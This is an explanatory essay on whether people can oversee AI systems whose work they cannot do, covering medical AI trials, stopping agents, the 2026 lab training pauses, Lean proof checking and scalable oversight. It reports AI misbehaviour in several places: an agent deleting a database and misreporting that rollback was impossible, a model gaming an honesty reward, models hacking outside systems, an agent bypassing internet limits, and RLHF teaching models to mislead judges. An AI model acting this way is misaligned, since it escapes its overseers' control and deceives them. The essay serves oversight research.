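Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to test for this damage in primary care clinics. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

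*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that looks for disease in photographs of the eye on 900 people at ten clinics. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and one algorithm checked whether the images were good enough before another looked for disease. After three failed attempts, staff gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times. If the images were still too poor, the software gave no diagnosis.

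Certified photographers also took larger and better images of the same eyes. Three expert readers graded these without seeing the AI's results, and the majority decided. For the 852 people with a complete expert grading, the results were:

| AI result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images too poor | 10 | 23 |

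After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, so the false-alarm rate was 9.3 percent. The hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.5. The software detected disease in all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow.

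The device rejected the images of 33 people, about 4 percent, as too poor. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that treated a rejection as an all-clear would have missed those ten. Rejecting images protects patients only if somebody then sends them to an eye specialist.

IDx, which made the software, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end, so the company could not adjust the software during the trial. The test was also limited to diabetic eye disease. Of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, the software flagged only five. A patient who hears "not detected" might wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

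### From the trial to the clinic

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is one of three systems with FDA clearance according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, or one of four according to Retina Today. Another, AEYE-DS, needs only one image of each eye and can use a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three studies AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent, a specificity of 89 to 94 percent, and usable images from more than 99 percent of patients. Several of these researchers work for its manufacturer. The studies also included few people with the disease, so the sensitivity could be considerably lower or somewhat higher.

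Results can be much worse when clinics use a test differently. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff did not use eye drops and could not retake images the software rejected. They got no image from 10.5 percent of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1 percent, so more than a third received no result.

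Among patients who did get one, the AI rated the disease as less severe than an eye specialist did in 4.8 percent of cases and more severe in 41 percent. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates harmless to the patient, but overestimates could fill specialists' appointments with people who do not need to be seen.

Even taking the photographs required practice. One medical student's share of rejected images fell from 46.9 percent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 percent after a break of 196 days. The sample is small, but it suggests that a device can remove the need for a specialist's skill and still depend on a simpler skill that fades without practice.

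Few American patients seem to get these tests. Between 2021 and 2023, clinics billed for AI screening only 3,440 times, equivalent to about 0.09 percent of adults with diabetes, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* also notes that most of the evidence concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes. Saving patients' sight also depends on whether those the test flags see a specialist.

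### What an AI agent lacks

The landing system, the defibrillator and the eye test have several protections in common:

| | Fail-operational landing | Defibrillator | Eye test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Land on a suitable runway | Decide whether to shock | Detect one disease |
| Known right answer for testing | A safe touchdown | Rhythms that specialists have labelled | Expert grading |
| Built-in refusal | A fault above the alert height ends the approach | No shock | No diagnosis from poor images |
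| Redundancy | A second channel | Repeated checks of the rhythm | Several overlapping detectors |
| Defined referral | The pilots | An ambulance crew | An eye specialist |

The redundancy is weakest in the medical devices. Repeating an analysis may correct for a brief disturbance, but the same software can make the same mistake twice. A system can also refuse safely only if there is a tolerable alternative. A clinic can refer a patient whose images are too poor to analyze, but Autoland has to land somewhere even in bad conditions.

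All of these protections are weaker for a general-purpose AI agent, such as the one that deleted Lemkin's database. Users can ask it to do almost anything. Developers test agents on problems with known answers, but a good average score is weak evidence of how an agent will do on an unusual task that nobody has tested. Developers also update their models, so earlier results may no longer apply, whereas IDx-DR stayed locked throughout its trial.

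An agent can decline a task or ask for help, but the same model that would do the task often makes that decision. If the model misunderstands the task, it may also fail to recognise that it should stop. In IDx-DR, by contrast, a separate algorithm rejects poor images, and researchers have measured how often it does so.

Running several copies of an agent provides some redundancy, but copies of one model may share its errors, like flight computers running the same faulty program. In Sumner's translation of Bun, the existing tests were a better safeguard because they did not rely on an AI reviewer's judgment. Users usually have to decide for themselves when to call an expert, and they may not know when they need one.

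A company can add many of these protections by restricting what an agent does. For example, it could limit an agent to refunds below a fixed amount, test it on claims that staff have already decided, and have it send unclear cases to a named employee. The agent would be much easier to oversee, but it would no longer be general-purpose.

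## If nobody can take over, is stopping the AI enough?

An overseer who cannot do an AI agent's work can usually still switch it off. But someone who cannot drive gains little by switching off a Level 2 driver-assistance feature, because the car keeps moving. Stopping the system can replace taking over only if the system has a safe state to stop in and the overseer can tell, without expert knowledge, when to stop it. People also need a way to manage without the system or to restart it.

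### Three agents and one stop button

Suppose an AI agent is drafting a report for a manager. The manager can stop the agent at any point, and the unfinished draft harms nobody unless it is sent. Someone else can write the report, or it can be late. The manager may not spot a false claim in fluent text, but has time to ask someone who would.

A second agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. If the agent stops halfway, some records may exist only in the new database while the website still reads from the old one. Engineers avoid this by copying records instead of moving them, and by grouping changes into *transactions*, which a database either completes in full or cancels. Stopping then does little more than delay the migration, as long as the old database stays in use. Once customers start placing orders in the new one, switching back loses those orders.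 An overseer who doesn't know how far the agent has got can't tell whether stopping is safe, so somebody who understands the migration has to mark the safe stopping points beforehand.

A third agent runs a hospital's repeat prescriptions. If it gets one prescription in a thousand wrong, switching it off may do more harm to the other 999 patients than leaving it on. The safe state here is a reduced service, such as an older version of the software or pharmacists working from paper forms. The hospital has to keep that service ready, and its staff have to practise using it. The service also needs enough capacity to serve every patient at once, whereas San Francisco's stalled robotaxis had only a small remote staff to free them.

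### Staff who could not tell what to stop

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 while its staff tried to stop a fault they did not understand. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, described the events in its 2013 order against the firm. When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. On the missed server, the setting still started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order. When the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that customers had already bought or sold.

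Over 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's technology staff had access to every server, but they did not know where the fault was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to make the same error as the eighth.

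Shutting down all eight servers would probably have ended the losses without anyone having to find the fault. It would also have held up sound orders at Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident.

Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. A rule could have stopped trading at that limit without anyone understanding the fault.

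### A number anyone can read

American stock exchanges have a rule like this for the whole market. They halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close, halt it again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020, as Covid spread, these *circuit breakers* halted trading on four days without anyone having to decide whether the selling was a mistake.

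Trading can stop fairly safely because investors keep their shares and know in advance when the halt will end. A halt mainly hurts people who urgently need to sell. A badly chosen threshold can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, possibly because investors rushed to sell before a halt, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

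The number also has to measure something the fault changes. Market-wide circuit breakers did not help with Knight, whose errors disrupted individual stocks without causing the whole market to crash. For an AI agent, useful numbers might include records deleted, money spent or messages sent. An overseer who cannot write code could still set a limit of 100 deletions. That would catch an agent that deletes far too much, but a limit on quantity will not catch a single wrong dose or a legal brief that misreads a case.

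### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own AI work in 2026, and no person took it over. Much of that work was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and receives rewards for good results. This training has a convenient safe state, because a company can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and continue from it later.

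Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training in February. Its model Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began.

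The companies' later pauses were longer:

| | What stopped | Evidence | How long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could vet them | About a month | A rebuilt review process and new certification for repaired environments |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | A real attack by its models, and early signs of a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for some work | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
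| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Three cases of unauthorised access to real computer systems | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Automatic blocking of suspect actions, and new rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | One agent's contact with an outside chatbot | 11 days | Repairs, security tests and no internet access |
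| Anthropic, from November | The start of training for its next model | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress by January |

The July attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Stopping the AI could prevent another attack but not undo the break-ins.

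On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI did this because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Specialists ran the tests, but the rule for acting on them was simple. If OpenAI could not yet rule out that the model was dangerous, that was reason enough to pause the work.

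OpenAI has a similar rule for monitoring training runs. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This suits overseers who don't understand what an AI is doing, because their uncertainty is itself a reason to stop.

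On 20 September, OpenAI was quicker to detect a problem than to stop it. An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to have no live internet access. An alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it ought to have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as allowed. Anyone could have understood the alert, but the people who received it also needed to know that they were responsible for stopping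 the run.

OpenAI abandoned that training run and then widened the pause to its other most capable models. ChatGPT and its service for outside developers kept running. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count. That count seems to start on the day of the incident, so the wider pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, was probably shorter.

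OpenAI had decided to restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further security tests. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access for now, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Overseers therefore no longer have to judge which uses of the internet are acceptable during that training.

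Outsiders could see that OpenAI had stopped, but could not easily tell whether it was safe to restart. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Restarting generally takes more expertise than stopping, because somebody has to judge whether the repair worked and whether similar faults remain.

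Anthropic began its latest pause before training the model, when there was nothing yet to switch off. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial stage of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

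These pauses mostly affected the companies' own research, whereas a stop in June affected customers. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted its controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Customers had had little time to depend on the new models, so switching off a model that hospitals had used for years would be a much harder test.

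### What a needless stop costs

An overseer with limited skill will also stop sound work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1 percent are faulty. The overseer has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 990 | 1,050 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,910 | 8,950 |
| All actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 1,050 flags, or about 6 percent, are justified. An overseer who stops the agent at every flag makes 990 needless stops to prevent 60 harms, or 16.5 needless stops per harm. Stopping at every flag is better than never stopping only if the loss from a harm, minus the loss from the stop that prevents it, is more than 16.5 times the loss from a needless stop.

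If a needless stop costs $2 of a manager's time, stopping at every flag is worthwhile when the average fault would do more than $33 of harm. If a needless stop interrupts a service and costs $20,000, the average fault would have to do more than $330,000 of harm. Both harm thresholds double if stops come late and prevent only half the harm.

The ratio of needless stops to justified ones also rises as the AI improves. If only one action in a thousand is faulty and the overseer's skill stays the same, the overseer makes 166.5 needless stops for each justified one.

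A stricter threshold may help. If the same overseer flagged only 2 percent of sound actions, they would catch about 30 percent of the faulty ones, with d′ unchanged at about 1.5. In the original example, that means about 30 justified stops and 198 needless ones. If each harm is as bad as 20 needless stops, the net benefit of the looser threshold is equal to avoiding 60 × 20 − 990 = 210 needless stops, and that of the stricter one to avoiding about 30 × 20 − 198 = 402. The overseer should therefore use the stricter threshold, although stopping at every flag under the looser one is still better than never stopping.

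People can also learn to ignore flags when false alarms are frequent. If 94 percent of flags are false, dismissing one is usually right. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic flags as false alarms, which left flawed training environments in use for longer. It does not report how many of the flags were false, so we can't tell whether frequent false alarms led to these mistakes.

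A company pays for its own pauses, but other people may suffer much of the harm it fails to prevent. If it bears only a fifth of that harm, stopping at every flag is worthwhile for the company only when the total harm exceeds 82.5 times the cost of a needless stop. Competition further raises the cost of pausing. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

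### Actions that somebody can undo

An organisation can reduce the harm from both missed faults and needless stops by making an agent's actions reversible. A faulty database migration does less damage if the old database remains intact, and an agent that was stopped needlessly can resume from a checkpoint.

Reversibility doesn't necessarily make stopping at every flag worthwhile. If it cuts both the harm from a missed problem and the disruption from a needless stop by nine-tenths, each mistake is less serious but the ratio between them stays the same. If it reduces the harm much more than the disruption, the overseer should stop the agent less often and undo its mistakes afterwards.

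The company can then stop the agent only before actions that nobody can undo. If only 20 of the agent's 10,000 actions are irreversible, such as deleting the old database, the company may be able to afford to have an expert check each one. The agent should not decide which actions are irreversible, since it may misjudge them.

Staged permissions limit the damage further. The agent might first only read the data, then change a test copy, then move 100 customers' records, and finally move the other 9,900. If the migration fails visibly at the third stage, the failure affects at most 100 customers.

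However, some harms cannot be reversed, such as a leak of private records or a dangerous dose that a patient has already taken. Other mistakes can be reversed only if someone notices them in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot use them to repair an error it discovers after 60. The overseer also has to know that the undo works. Lemkin did not know this when his agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. An overseer can test the undo without much expertise by deleting a dummy record and restoring it before giving the agent access to real ones.

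Somebody still has to decide when the agent is ready for the next stage. If a checker finds no faults in 299 randomly chosen actions, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such actions are faulty. But this holds only if the checker would have recognised any fault, and if the agent behaves the same way once it has wider permissions.

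## Can someone who cannot do a task judge how it was done?

For some tasks, recognising a fault takes much less skill than doing the work. Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. If they try the prime numbers in order, they will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But if an AI answers 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how the AI found it.

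Some claims are harder to check than others. If the AI answers that 8,053 has no such factors, no single multiplication can confirm it. The simplest check is to divide by all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as looking for the factors. Similarly, one search can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not that the brief hasn't left out an important one.

### How a computer checks a proof

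Checking a mathematical proof usually takes an expert, but software called a *proof assistant* can do it mechanically. A mathematician or an AI writes the claim and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the earlier steps and the axioms of mathematics, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

In the proof assistant Lean, authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so a reader has to check that no gaps remain and that nobody has added an extra axiom. After that, the reader doesn't need to trust the author or understand the proof.

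On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain problems. It had been more confident about a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which it helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

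Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

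*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

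### What Lean does not settle

A Lean proof answers only the first of these questions:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal proof establish the formal statement? | Anyone who can run Lean |
| Does the formal statement mean what the manuscript claims? | Someone who understands the claim and its definitions |
| Is the written argument sound? | Someone who can follow the argument |

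The formal statement can be wrong. For example, an AI might write in Lean the unproved conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" as "odd". The proof is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept this proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved.

Real mismatches are usually harder to spot. One OpenAI manuscript concerns a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Lean version leaves out the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its documentation, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about it.

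Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement in depth, yet later audits by AI models revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In 7 other cases, the published paper itself had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues also note that another collection, of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind.

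Lean still greatly reduces the work that needs an expert. In a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. According to Qiu and colleagues, a tool picks out 14 of these whose meaning a person needs to check. A mathematician who could never have found the proof may well be able to read those 14, but someone with no mathematical training probably can't.

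The written argument can be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave an AI a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The AI used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof showed that the claim was true but gave no reason to trust the written proof.

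Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The written paper at one point bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

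A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. Mathematicians often break a long proof into intermediate claims so that readers can follow it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that 40 percent of the OpenAI Lean proofs examined would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent in Lean's main library, which was written mostly by people. The written manuscripts vary in quality too. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

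Without a formal proof to rely on, even specialists can need a long time to judge a result. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first.

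### One chess move and a hundred games

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A weak chess player who sees a grandmaster give up a queen can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, because the reason may lie ten moves ahead. But anyone who knows the rules can see who won. If the grandmaster has won 90 of 100 games against strong opponents, a weak player can reasonably expect the grandmaster to win the next one.

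A good track record can help an overseer decide which AI system to use, but not which of its actions to stop. A weak player who overruled a strong chess program whenever its move looked odd would probably make it lose more games. An overseer who cannot do the task may do more good by choosing the system and setting its limits beforehand than by intervening while it works.

The record must also include the failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems in total, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 families of results answers one of those problems, OpenAI published results on about 9 percent of them. The successes alone don't show which problems the model failed to solve, or how often it produced a convincing but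 wrong proof.

Even with a complete record, an overseer may learn little about rare harms. Suppose one agent causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another in 1 of every 10,000. After 1,000 tasks, the first has a 37 percent chance of having caused no serious harm, and the second a 90 percent chance. An overseer could easily see two clean records and be unable to tell which agent causes harm ten times as often. To be 95 percent confident that an agent causes serious harm less than once in 10,000 tasks, the overseer would need to see about 30,000 consecutive tasks without any.

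Delayed harms make it hard to judge an AI by its track record, even when those harms are common. An error in a tax return may go unnoticed until an auditor examines it three years later. If the developer replaces its model every six months, the first complete three-year record will be of a model that is six versions old. A record may also mislead if the new work is harder than the old.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

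The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). An overseer has the same problem when an AI contradicts a human professional, or when two AIs contradict each other. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
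3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

A novice often cannot judge whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggested that the novice might still notice if one expert keeps answering objections and the other has no reply. This is weak evidence even with people, since a quick and confident reply may only show skill at debating. It is weaker with an AI, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is correct. Some researchers have a second AI argue the other side, which might make the exchange more informative.

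Agreement counts for less when the experts' opinions depend on each other. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Suppose an AI answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the overseer initially thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. If the AI answers "yes", that answer has an 80 percent chance of being correct. If a second AI is equally accurate, makes its mistakes independently and also answers "yes", the chance rises to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94 percent. If the second AI is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80 percent. Models from different companies probably fall in between, because they are trained on much of the same text.

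Patients can rely on a doctor's credentials because qualified examiners assessed the same person who treats them. Test results could serve the same purpose for an AI if independent experts tested the version the overseer is using. But a novice may misunderstand what the experts have endorsed. A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on its October release of mathematical results and stressed that their involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Yet Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the group.

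An overseer can usually find out that an AI's developer has a commercial interest in its success. That interest is a good reason to prefer outside tests, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. Biases that come from training are harder for a novice to discover. For example, a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to please people even when that makes its answers less accurate.

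Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. He pointed out that novices can sometimes easily check a claim later, even if they couldn't judge it when an expert made it. Predicting an eclipse takes astronomy, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. An AI's record can be better evidence than a person's in one respect, because a developer can test the same version on thousands of problems. However, somebody has to know the right answers, as the expert readers did in the IDx-DR trial.

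Track records and independent appraisals therefore seem to keep the most value as evidence when the expert is an AI, at least for frequent tasks with quick results. The overseer still can't tell from them which individual answers are wrong.

### How well people judge without AI help

Several experiments have tested how well people judge individual answers without an AI critic to help them. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose patients from eight chest X-rays. The physicians in the second group use X-rays in their work but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told participants that some of it came from an AI.

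Radiologists and other physicians both made significantly worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. About 28 percent of the radiologists were misled by wrong advice both times they received it, compared with 42 percent of the other physicians. About 28 percent of the radiologists and 17 percent of the others resisted it both times. Expertise helped, but most radiologists were still misled at least once.

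Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a larger effect of experience in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The percentage of mammograms they rated correctly depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
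| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right might therefore not notice that it has assigned the wrong overseer unless it plants some errors.

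All these doctors had some training in the task. *GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues, also tested people outside their field. It collected 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 percent.

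The non-experts in GPQA answered the questions themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well they would have judged someone else's answers. Still, it suggests that intelligence, time and a search engine often can't replace knowledge of the field. AI models have since outscored the experts, so a model may now answer such questions better than any overseer available to check it.

Training an AI to satisfy its judges can make its answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. After this training, the model more often convinced people that its answers were correct, but it was no better at the tasks.

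People accepted 65.1 percent of the wrong answers to questions about a long text, up from 41.0 percent, and 47.9 percent of the wrong answers to programming problems, up from 29.6 percent. The models were much weaker than today's, and judges with more time might have done better. But an overseer who has to check hundreds of answers a day may have even less time than these judges did.

People without medical training also had difficulty judging medical answers in an experiment by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The 300 participants rated answers written by doctors and answers written by an AI. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into more and less accurate ones. On average, participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

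How much experts and lay readers disagree about writing style seems to depend on the AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had experts and lay readers compare passages by trained writers with AI imitations of well-known authors. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers were divided. When the researchers further trained the AI on an author's complete works, both groups tended to prefer the AI's writing. The comparisons had no right answers, so they don't show that lay readers could find factual errors as well as experts.

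Experts remain useful for judging long pieces of AI work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Because these researchers had worked on the same questions, they were unusually well placed to judge, but they may also have favoured their own approach. The two cases do not show whether a researcher from another field would also have rejected the papers.

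## Can AI assistance make up for what the overseer does not know?

An overseer who cannot judge an AI's work alone might be able to do so with help from another AI. Researchers call this kind of method *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task needs. Of a competent fallback's five abilities, AI help mainly improves noticing and judging. The overseer still can't take over, but may know better when to stop the AI.

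### One script and three kinds of help

Suppose an AI agent has written a script that copies a company's customer records into a new database and then deletes the old one. A manager who cannot read code has to decide whether to run it, and wants to know whether the script will lose any records.

In *decomposition*, a second AI splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the script copies every customer, whether it checks the copies before it deletes anything, and what happens if it crashes halfway. The manager can answer some of these by running the script on a test copy, counting the customers before and after, and stopping it partway through. If a smaller question is still too hard, the AI splits it again. The manager then combines the answers, but they settle the original question only if the AI left nothing out. If none of the smaller questions covers whether each order still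 belongs to the right customer, every answer could be correct and the script could still do serious damage.

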